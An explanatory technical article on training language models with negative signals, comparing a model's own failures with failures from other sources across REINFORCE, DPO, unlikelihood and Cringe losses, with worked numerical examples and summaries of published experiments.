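# Training language models on their own failures or on failures from elsewhere

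## What a negative training signal is and whose failures it can use

A language model trained only on large amounts of text needs further training before it answers questions well. Most of that training uses good answers, but some uses bad ones, which may be false, harmful, repetitive, or just worse than another answer to the same question. Any use of a bad output in training is a negative training signal. The bad output may come from the model under training, an older version of it, another model, a person, or an editor who spoils a good answer. Generating fresh samples takes computing time at every step, while anyone can download a file of old failures once and reuse it, so it matters in practice which source improves a model more.

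### Five wrong answers to one question

Suppose the prompt is "A shop has 12 lamps. It sells 5, then receives 3 more. How many lamps does it have?" The right answer is 10. Here are five invented wrong answers.

| Wrong answer | Origin | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| "12 − 5 = 7, and 7 − 3 = 4. The shop has 4 lamps." | The model as it stands today | On-policy |
| "12 + 3 = 15. The shop has 15 lamps." | Last month's checkpoint, a saved copy of the same model | Stale |
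| "12 − 5 = 8, and 8 + 3 = 11. The shop has 11 lamps." | Another company's model | External |
| "20, you just add them all up" | A schoolchild | External |
| "12 − 5 = 6, and 6 + 3 = 9. The shop has 9 lamps." | Today's model got it right; an editor changed the 7 to a 6 and carried the error through | Hybrid |

Under the definition, the edited answer is external because the model never produced it, even though nearly every word came from the model. The probability that the model assigns to any of these answers measures its distance from the model more finely than a label of origin can.

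A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these along a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, apply the term to models in every kind of training that follows pretraining. Researchers mostly work with a response's log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. It is zero when a response is certain and falls without limit as the response becomes less likely.

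In an invented example using the lamp answers, the model gives each of the 20 tokens in its own wrong answer a probability of 0.9. The answer's log-probability is then about −2.1, or a 12 percent chance. If the editor's false "6" has a probability of 0.001 and the other 19 tokens stay at 0.9, the log-probability drops to −8.9, about one chance in 7,400. Twenty tokens of somebody else's phrasing, at 0.3 each, have a log-probability of about −24. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flips the sign of this quantity and calls it remoteness, a measure of how unlikely a past action has become for the policy that is now learning from it. Failures therefore vary in remoteness, and the current model's frequent mistakes are the least remote.

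A failure's origin doesn't determine how likely the current model is to produce it. The model may still give last month's "15" today, or training may have made that answer very rare. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measure age and likelihood separately for systems that sample and train at the same time. They count staleness in policy versions, averaged over the tokens of a response, because a long response can span several updates. They also measure how much the log-probability of the response has shifted since the model sampled it. A response can be several versions old and still be nearly on-policy, because its likelihood has hardly changed. Conversely, an on-policy failure becomes stale as soon as one update changes the model.

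The literature's terms obscure some of these differences. Zhao and colleagues divide training into on-policy and off-policy, and count replayed samples from earlier policies as off-policy. *BPO* (2024) also distinguishes *offline* training, which uses a fixed dataset, from *online* training, which adds samples from intermediate versions of the model. It calls training on-policy only if it always samples from the current version. Under these definitions, a run that keeps collecting samples but trains on those from last month is online but not on-policy.

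Some methods build the scale into training. *WPO* (Zhou et al., 2024) weights each training pair by its probability under the current policy, normalised for length because a long response has a low total probability whatever its origin. In the hybrid case, normalising obscures how unlikely the error is. The edited lamp answer averages 0.64 per token, closer to the model's own 0.9 than to the outsider's 0.3, even though the one token that carries the error has a probability of about one in a thousand.

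### Three uses of a failure

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard order of training. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to raise the probability of good responses, typically written by people. This stage uses no failures. Developers then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. It learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt (for "win" and "lose"). Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices likely. In the final stage, reinforcement learning,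 the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the policy shifts towards responses with higher scores. For questions with checkable answers, such as the lamp problem, a program can replace the reward model and return +1 or −1. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses this setting.

Training can use a failure in three ways: by making the model less likely to produce that failure, by ranking it below a better response, or by teaching a model to criticise it.

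REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement-learning algorithms, pushes down directly. Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, which gives the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $R(x,y)$ the reward and $b$ a baseline, for instance the running average of past rewards. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make $y$ more probable. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses that the policy itself samples. When a response earns more than the baseline, the parameters move in that direction. When it earns less, the bracket $(R - b)$ is negative and the step runs backwards, so the response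 becomes less probable; the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains the same reversal for a negative return. Writing $A$ for $R - b$, and $A^+$ and $A^-$ for the sizes of its positive and negative parts, the bracketed average splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A^+ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[A^- \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

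The second term is the *negative gradient*. Suppose the policy answers the lamp problem four times and gets three right, with a reward of +1 for each right answer and −1 for the wrong one. If the average reward, 0.5, is the baseline, each right answer gets a weight of 0.5 and the wrong one gets −1.5. If the rewards were 1 and 0 instead, the negative gradient would depend on the baseline, because without one the wrong answer would have a weight of zero.

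The $\pi_\theta$ under the expectation means that the model being trained generates the failures it learns from. If an answer appears only about once in 7,400 samples, on-policy training rarely lowers its probability directly. If another source $\mu$ replaces $\pi_\theta$, whoever compiles the data decides how often the answer appears. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux et al., 2025) calls this the naive off-policy use of REINFORCE and points out that its negative term is unbounded, because a log-probability can fall forever. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, with a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ on a token of probability $p$.

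Ranking is the business of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from how far training has shifted the log-probability of a response:

$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which the run starts, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. The shift $d(y)$ is therefore zero for every response at the start. The loss depends on the margin $m$ between the shifts of the chosen and rejected responses:

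$$m = \beta\,\big[d(y_w) - d(y_l)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the policy near the reference model. $\mathcal{D}$ is now a dataset of preference pairs. The loss falls as the margin grows, and one step of training moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

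The $y_l$ term in the bracket is the negative gradient. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half at the start, when the policy and reference model are identical, and shrinks towards zero as the margin $m$ between the two responses grows.

The loss does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes, the margin can grow because the chosen response's log-probability rises, because the rejected one's falls, or because both fall and the rejected one's falls further. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the chosen response loses 2 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 12, the margin is 1 and the loss on that pair drops from 0.69 to 0.31.

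In DPO, the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ determines whose failures the model trains on. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, describe the typical case, in which developers sample the pairs from the reference model. The data are then on-policy at the first training step but become less so as the policy changes. Public datasets often contain other models' responses. Rafailov and colleagues try to reduce the resulting distribution shift by first fitting the reference model to the chosen responses. The DPO loss treats pairs from the current policy and pairs from elsewhere equally, which Zhou and colleagues criticize.

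Training on criticism differs because the failure is part of the input. The model is given the prompt together with the wrong lamp answer, and the target is a critique such as "the delivery adds to the stock, so the last step should be 7 + 3". Training raises the probability of the critique and need not lower the probability of the wrong answer. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two related methods in its survey of earlier work. In one, a stronger model rewrites a wrong solution into a correct one. In the other, the wrong solution is kept but marked as wrong. The source of the failures determines which errors a critic practises on, and these may not be the errors it later has to find.

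### What "teaches more" can mean

Suppose an experimenter trains two copies of a policy with the same prompts, method and budget. The runs differ only in that one copy trains on failures the policy samples and the other on failures from elsewhere. Which copy does better depends on what the experimenter measures.

The narrowest measure is how often the same failure recurs, such as how often the model still subtracts deliveries. A broader one is general performance, such as accuracy on a whole mathematics benchmark. A third is transfer, which is whether the lesson carries over to a setting absent from training, such as a stock ledger that lists deliveries in a column of figures. The last is damage elsewhere, since training that removes a fault can also remove something useful. Zhao and colleagues call it "support attrition" when a model no longer shows behaviour that it showed with some regularity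 before training.

Training on the model's own current mistakes directly targets repeats of them, but it doesn't address a mistake that the model will start making only when its users change. A set of external failures might cover that future mistake, but most of its examples might show faults the model never had.

Even within one meaning, the choice of metric matters. Zhu and colleagues report Pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that has become more reliable but less varied can gain at $k = 1$ and lose at $k = 256$. Results also depend on how the budget is defined. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares policies whose output distributions are equally far from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. A comparison at equal computing time would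 be less favorable to fresh sampling.

### What else changes with the source

It is hard to vary the source of the failures while keeping everything else equal. When the source changes, four other things often change too: how plausible the failures are, where the chosen responses come from, how good the labels are, and how diverse the data are. Any of these could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the source.

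Some wrong answers are much more plausible than others. The schoolchild's "20, you just add them all up" is easy to tell from a correct solution, while "12 − 5 = 6, and 6 + 3 = 9" has the right form and one bad step. Di and colleagues argue that obvious errors teach only coarse distinctions, while coherent but wrong reasoning teaches finer ones. They add that crude editing does not produce coherent wrong reasoning, since a reward model easily detects an error made by breaking the logic of a solution. So if training on a model's own failures works better than training on edited ones, the reason may be that its own failures were harder to spot. *AIR* (2025) partly controls for this by mixing responses from the trained model and from other models in different proportions while keeping the spread of quality gaps between chosen and rejected responses the same in every mixture.

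Preference training pairs each rejected response with a chosen one, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the rejected response. If a developer pairs a stronger model's good answers with the trained model's own bad ones, the two sides differ in style (phrasing, length and layout) as well as correctness, and the trained model can widen the margin between them by learning the style alone. *More is Less* (2025) suggests that something like this happens in safety training on pairs from several models. A fair test of where failures should come from has to keep the chosen responses fixed and vary only the rejected ones.

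Whether a response counts as a failure depends on its label. People may have ranked the responses in a public dataset, but a reward model usually scores on-policy samples, which can number in the thousands. Tajwar and colleagues stress that these scores are a learned stand-in for human judgement, so new samples add no new human opinion. Tang and colleagues consider the possibility that a separate preference model is an advantage, because it may judge pairs more accurately than a policy that has to learn to judge and write at once. A noisier labeller marks some good answers as bad, and training then makes those answers less likely.

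Diversity can bias a comparison between on-policy and external data in either direction. A public dataset may pool the work of many models, while repeated samples from one policy tend to resemble each other. However, Tang and colleagues list the hypothesis that online data cover a wider range of responses, because the policy changes as it trains and keeps producing new kinds. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of origin. Besides a model's own responses and a public dataset, they built a third set from another model's responses to the same prompts, and had one preference model label all three. The third set is external, like the public one, but less varied and of higher quality, so a difference in results between those two cannot come from on-policy sampling.

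## Penalising repetition in human text and in the model's own text

Repetition is a convenient failure to start with because a program can detect it, without relying on a noisy labeller. Language models of the late 2010s repeated themselves badly. Asked to continue a sentence about the languages in a song, one wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) tried to fix this with two methods, one that penalises repetition at positions in human-written text and another that penalises it in text the model has just written. Their experiment is therefore also an early side-by-side test of the two sources.

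### How the penalty works

Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the true next token. Unlikelihood training adds a second term, which applies to a set $\mathcal{C}_t$ of unwanted tokens at position $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}^t = -\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

For a single unwanted token of probability $p$, the loss is zero at $p = 0$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. How hard it pushes depends on its gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores $a_i$ that the model turns into probabilities through $p_i = e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$. When the unwanted token's own logit rises, its probability rises at the rate $p(1-p)$. The chain rule then gives

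$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_c}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{1}{1-p} \cdot p(1-p) = p$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to the token's probability $p$. The logit therefore drops much more for a likely failure than for an unlikely one, where it barely changes.

In the lamp example, each token in the model's own wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 and gets a push of 0.9. The editor's false "6" has a probability of 0.001, so its push is 900 times weaker. The 19 tokens around it still get 0.9 each, though most of them are harmless. A token-level penalty on the edited answer would therefore fall almost entirely on tokens other than the error. Reinforcement learning instead lowers $\log p$, so its push on the same logit is $1-p$, which is largest for unlikely failures.

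Every other token $j$ has a gradient of $-p\,p_j/(1-p)$, so its logit rises in proportion to its own probability. These upward pushes add up to $p$, the size of the downward push on the penalised token. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) extends the result to a set of rejected tokens with total probability $m$, penalised by $-\log(1-m)$. The sizes of all the pushes then sum to $2m$, so they shrink as the rejected tokens become less likely.

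### Human prefixes against the model's own continuations

The token-level version trains the model on human text and, at each position, treats every earlier token in the passage as unwanted, except the true next token. The push against each unwanted token equals $p$, the probability the model gives it, so the push is large only for tokens the model is inclined to repeat. The negatives therefore already reflect the model's own tendencies, even though a person wrote the text.

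In the sequence-level version, the model is given 50 tokens of human text and generates the next 100 by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The loss then penalises each token in a repeated n-gram, a run of n tokens that has already appeared in the continuation. Because the model generated these repetitions itself, they are on-policy failures.

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They trained the token-level model from scratch for up to 150,000 updates. They used the sequence-level loss only to fine-tune a finished model for 1,500 updates, about half of which used the model's original loss instead. The test results below include beam search, which keeps the ten best partial continuations at each step. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so lower is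 better.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Repeated 4-grams, beam search | Wrong repeats as next token after human text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.442 | 0.523 | 0.352 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 0.283 | 0.336 | 0.311 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 0.137 | 0.019 | 0.335 | 25.42 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 | 0.293 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | – | – | – |

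The sequence-level penalty reduces repetition in the model's own continuations clearly more than the token-level penalty does, with a hundredth of the updates and no loss in perplexity. When the model predicts one token after a human prefix, the token-level penalty removes more wrong repeats (fourth column). Each version does best on the kind of text and repetition it was trained on. The token-level penalty still cuts repetition in the model's greedy continuations by 36 percent, although it wasn't trained on them. Both penalties lead to about 13,000 distinct tokens across the greedy continuations, compared with 10,800 for ordinary training.

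Crowdworkers who compared pairs of continuations mostly agreed with the automatic scores. They preferred the sequence-level model to the ordinary one in 41 of 58 comparisons, and the token-level model to the ordinary one in 17 of 30, though chance could explain the second result. They preferred the combined model to the token-level one by 56 to 19, but to the sequence-level one by only 38 to 27, which chance could also explain. Nobody compared the token-level and sequence-level models directly. The workers also read beam-search output, where the token-level and sequence-level models differ most in repetition.

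### Was it the text or the rule?

The comparison is seriously confounded because the switch from human to model-written text also changed the rule for picking negatives, from "any earlier token" to "any token in a repeated n-gram". The second rule is close to the test metric, so it might have worked better on any text. The timing of the penalty also differed, though a run with GPT-2 suggests that extra fine-tuning alone does little. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered GPT-2's repetition rate from 0.506 to 0.460, while sequence-level fine-tuning lowered it to 0.042.

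In an appendix to the same paper, Welleck and colleagues tested how much the n-gram rule matters by keeping the model's own continuations but penalising a random 10 percent of the tokens, whether or not they were repeats. With greedy decoding on the validation set, the repetition rate was 0.429 after ordinary training, 0.274 with the token-level penalty, 0.253 with random penalties on the model's own text, and 0.130 with the n-gram rule. Random penalties therefore achieved nearly three fifths of the n-gram rule's improvement over ordinary training. With beam search, the rate was 0.274 with random penalties and 0.018 with the n-gram rule, and the share was a little under half.

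This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model's own text matters by itself, because penalising random tokens still often penalises repetition. More than two fifths of the 4-grams in an untreated greedy continuation are duplicates, so a random token is often part of a loop. Tokens in a loop also tend to have high probabilities, and the gradient is largest for those tokens. The result also depends on the share of tokens penalised. At 90 percent, greedy repetition stayed at 0.434 and the number of distinct tokens fell by half. A cleaner test would apply the "any earlier token" rule to the model's own continuations. Applying the n-gram rule to human text would hardly work, because human text contains so few repeated n-grams.

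Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, planted the repetition themselves. They copied a human sentence until it filled the model's input, then trained the model to make each copy less likely than the one before. With the same dataset and network design as Welleck and colleagues, their method reduced repetition without raising perplexity, even though every penalised sentence came from outside the model. Their measurements suggest an explanation. After a single repetition, more than 90 percent of the tokens in a sentence became more likely than on first appearance, even when the sentence was a string of random words. The model may therefore be unlikely to write the planted sentence itself, but after a few copies it would readily continue the loop. For this failure, then, the training text need not be the model's own, provided it leads the model to the point where it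 would go wrong.

### Why errors compound

Welleck and colleagues justify the sequence-level loss by distribution shift. In ordinary training the model always continues a human-written prefix, but in use it continues a prefix that is partly its own output. Human text almost never contains loops, so a model that starts repeating itself has not been trained to stop.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the mathematics for imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert, such as a driver. Suppose the policy $\pi$ errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert $\pi^*$ visits. One slip can carry it into states the expert never visits, where it may go wrong at every later step. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, then

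$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is instead the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

With $T = 100$, the length of the continuations above, and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the first bound allows 10 extra mistakes, and the second, with $u = 1$, allows 0.1. The first is a worst case, but some tasks come near it. Suppose a model has to write a hundred zeros by copying the previous symbol, and miscopies one time in a thousand. After one slip it copies ones, and every symbol is wrong until it slips again. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for this kind of sequence prediction gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if slips did not spread. The second bound can lose its advantage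 where even the expert could not repair a mistake, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$.

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs the current policy, records what the expert would do in each state it reaches, and retrains on all the data collected so far. Much of that data is stale because it comes from states visited by earlier versions of the policy.

The argument concerns which states a policy visits, which for a language model means which prefixes it has to continue, and not which outputs training should make less likely. DAgger needs no negative signal, because the expert supplies the right action. The sequence-level loss uses the model's own prefixes but has no expert, so the model learns not to write "Portuguese" again without any indication of a better word. The bounds are therefore a reason to practise on the model's own prefixes, but not a reason to think that, after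 the same prefix, penalising the model's own bad token teaches it more than penalising one from elsewhere.

*Structural Automata* trains a parser, a model that translates sentences into a formal language. At each correct prefix, it penalises any of the parser's 32 most probable next tokens that break the language's rules. The penalised tokens are the parser's own likely predictions, but the parser never trains on a prefix that already contains an error.

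### From repetition to contradiction and preference

*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019), which appeared shortly before the unlikelihood loss, addressed two failures that are harder to detect than repetition. It used external text to reduce malicious replies and the model's own output to reduce dull ones. For malicious replies, He and Glass wrote 500 hostile sentences and searched for inputs that would make the model likely to produce them. The sentences were external, but the search brought them close to the model's own behaviour. After negative training on a dataset of technical-support chats, the share of sentences for which the search succeeded fell from 16.4 percent to zero, and on a separate list of similar sentences that were not used in training, it fell from 12.6 to 2 percent. For dull replies, they penalised replies the model gave too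 often, and in telephone conversations its most common reply fell from 37.4 to 9.8 percent of all replies.

The method of He and Glass lowers $\log p$, whose gradient does not shrink as a token's probability falls, and it had side effects. Common words such as "you" appeared in many of the hostile sentences and became less likely in every context. In the other experiment, the end-of-sentence marker appeared in every bad example, so it also became less likely and the model began to write long, ungrammatical replies. He and Glass had to exempt the common words from the penalty and weaken it for the marker.

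Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, penalised repetition in the model's own text but used human-labelled sentence pairs to penalise contradictions. Before training, the model ranked a neutral reply above a contradictory one in only 18 percent of cases; afterwards it did so in 78 percent. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. These external failures suited the unlikelihood loss well because the model already assigned them low perplexity, 12.5 against 36.7 for neutral replies, probably because a contradiction reuses most of the words it contradicts. The test only compares two given sentences, so it doesn't measure how often the model would contradict itself in free conversation.

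The unlikelihood loss has no say in what replaces an unwanted token. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, address this by sampling an alternative from the model's own top predictions and training the unwanted token to score below it. If $s^-$ and $s^+$ are the two logits, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big)$$

The gradient that lowers the unwanted token's score is one half when the two tokens score equally, and it shrinks as that score falls below the other token's. Training starts with labelled examples from people. In a second round, the model generates replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. The share of safe replies to toxic prompts was 86.7 percent with unlikelihood training, 94.5 percent after one round of Cringe and 99.9 percent after two.

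The gain in the second round may not come only from on-policy failures, because the round also added data and good examples. The classifier that labelled the replies also graded the result, though a separate toxicity detector showed a similar trend. In a third task, open-ended conversation, the second round raised the score on familiar topics from 17.5 to 18.0 and lowered it on unseen topics from 18.4 to 17.8. Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause.

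*Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extended the loss to preference pairs, with a gate that switches it off once the chosen response is much more likely than the rejected one. After a first round of training on human preference data, the model won 52.0 percent of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, as judged by a language model. After a second round, which added the model's own responses scored by a reward model, it won 54.7 percent. DPO gained slightly more from the same step, going from 50.2 to 53.6 percent. But the second round also added up to 20,000 new prompts and changed the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, so the gain cannot be credited to the failures.

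Unlikelihood losses are still used, now to train models on reasoning. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on correct solutions to which the models assigned low probability, and penalised 50,000 wrong solutions to which they assigned high probability. The wrong solutions came from a lightly tuned version of the same base model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 20.2 percent with conventional fine-tuning, 26.2 percent with the correct solutions alone, and 25.6 percent with the penalty added. After reinforcement learning, the penalty gave a slight advantage, with 29.0 percent against 28.4 without it, and on a 7-billion-parameter model the two methods tied at 41.3. The penalty's weight had to be as small as 0.0001, and tripling it cut accuracy on one competition from 35.4 to 26.7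 percent.

One explanation is that a long wrong solution consists mostly of sound steps in which the model is rightly confident, and a penalty on every token has its largest gradient on those steps. *Pivot-SD* (2026) limits the damage by applying the unlikelihood loss only to selected tokens in a model's failed attempts, so it doesn't penalise the valid syntax and correct algebra around them.

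## Reinforcement learning on another model's failures

Reinforcement learning minimises the $\log p$ of a failure, so it pushes hardest against failures that the model would almost never produce. An unlikelihood penalty has little effect on these. On-policy sampling rarely produces such failures, but a dataset of another model's mistakes can contain many of them.

### Why rare failures push hardest

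Treat each complete answer $i$ as one option with its own logit $a_i$ and probability $p_i$. If answer $k$ is a failure, the gradient of its log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial a_k} = 1 - p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial a_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq k)$$

Training moves against this gradient, so a step of size $\eta$ lowers the failure's logit by $\eta(1-p_k)$ and raises every other logit by $\eta p_j$. With $\eta = 1$, the failure's logit falls by 0.4 if its probability is 0.6, and by 0.999 if its probability is 0.001. The decrease therefore grows as training makes the failure rarer. The largest increase goes to the most probable other answer, whether or not it is correct.

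Suppose a model can give four answers to a question: a good one, its usual failure, another failure of its own, and a failure from elsewhere. The table shows each answer's probability before and after one step of size 1.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down the external failure | After pushing down the usual failure | After an average on-policy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
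| Usual failure | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Another own failure | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.12 | 0.099 |
| External failure | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Pushing down the external failure makes the good answer less likely and the usual failure more likely. The good answer's logit rises by 0.30, but its probability falls because the usual failure's logit rises more, by 0.60. After five such steps on the same external failure, the good answer has a probability of 0.03 and the usual failure 0.97. Pushing down the usual failure makes the good answer more likely. Applying the unlikelihood loss once to the external failure leaves all four probabilities unchanged to three decimal places.

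For small steps there is a simple rule. Pushing down answer $k$ makes answer $j$ more likely only if

$$p_j + p_k > \sum_i p_i^2$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent samples from the model agree, which is 0.46 here. The good answer meets the condition when training pushes down the usual failure (0.30 + 0.60), but not when it pushes down the external failure (0.30 + 0.001) or the model's other failure (0.30 + 0.099). A full step on that other failure cuts the good answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.26. The damage depends on how unlikely the failure is, so even a failure the model produced itself can cause it.

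On-policy training is safer because it seldom uses such failures. The model draws failure $k$ with probability $p_k$, so the average push from sampling it is $p_k(1-p_k)$, which is 0.24 for the usual failure and 0.001 for the external one. The last column of the table averages over everything the model might sample, counting no step when it samples the good answer. In that column, the good answer gains and the usual failure loses.

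The example leaves out generalisation. A real model computes all its answers with the same parameters, so lowering the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Training against another model's subtraction error might therefore reduce the trained model's own subtraction errors, which is the main benefit hoped for from external failures. It might also make good answers less likely if they share most of their words with the error. The example also has no training on good answers, and its step is far larger than a real one.

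### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this shift of probability the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a simple classifier, penalising one option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other option. They also described how likely options tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, with a stronger effect when the distribution is more peaked or the penalised option is rarer. The rule above gives the same trends, since a peaked distribution raises the threshold and a rare failure adds little to the left-hand side.

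The effect may explain why, in long DPO runs on a fixed dataset, the chosen response becomes less likely along with the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland also tracked many variants of both responses, and none of them became more likely. They argue that both responses start out unlikely because they usually come from people or other models, and that the lost probability moves to some other response the model already preferred. They suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after such training. Responses sampled from the model itself start with higher probabilities, so the effect is weaker when training pushes them down.

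Real training is more complicated than the proof because the push on the chosen response counteracts the squeeze, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Still, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes a remedy consistent with the explanation, fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses before running DPO. This makes those responses more likely before DPO pushes them down, which eases the squeezing. The responses still come from outside the model, so the remedy suggests that a failure's probability under the model matters here, rather than its source.

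DPO also limits its updates, by scaling each pair's gradient by the factor $\sigma(-m)$. But the margin $m$ measures change since the start of training, so at the first step the factor is the same for every pair, whether the rejected response has a probability of 0.6 or one in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities must widen by 29 before the factor drops to 0.05. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes squeezing to how weakly this factor limits the updates. When the rejected response is an "easy negative", its gradient stays disproportionately large and noisy even though the loss is already small.

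This diagnosis suggests gating only the rejected gradient, with a factor that shrinks as the rejected response becomes unlikely. WPO scales down the whole pair, so it also weakens the training signal from a good but unfamiliar chosen response. However, a gate that suppressed most rejected responses might lose some of DPO's ability to generalise. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO gradient and found that the negative half restrains the positive half early in training. Later, the negative half shapes how the model responds to inputs unlike the training data, which may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

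### Scaling failures by how likely the model is to repeat them

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* puts such a gate into reinforcement learning. It gives every success from the data source $\mu$ a weight of 1 and every failure the weight

$$w(y) = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},\; 1\right)$$

The fraction is the importance ratio, the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under the source. If the source produces the external failure half the time and the model produces it one time in a thousand, the weight is 0.002. Whenever the policy is less likely than the source to produce a failure, the average push on that failure is $\mu \cdot (\pi_\theta/\mu) \cdot (1-\pi_\theta) = \pi_\theta(1-\pi_\theta)$, the same as under on-policy sampling. The weight must be able to reach zero, because any fixed minimum above zero would leave the objective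 unbounded, as in the naive off-policy use of REINFORCE, and would eventually ruin the model.

Le Roux and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, then trained on them once without drawing new samples. The failures were therefore on-policy at first and became stale as the model changed.

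Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs didn't contain a final answer in the required form. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, made little progress. In this test it stopped lowering a failure's probability once that probability had fallen by 20 percent. DPO did better but stayed well below the tapered method. Training on the successes alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy, so the model did learn something from the stale failures.

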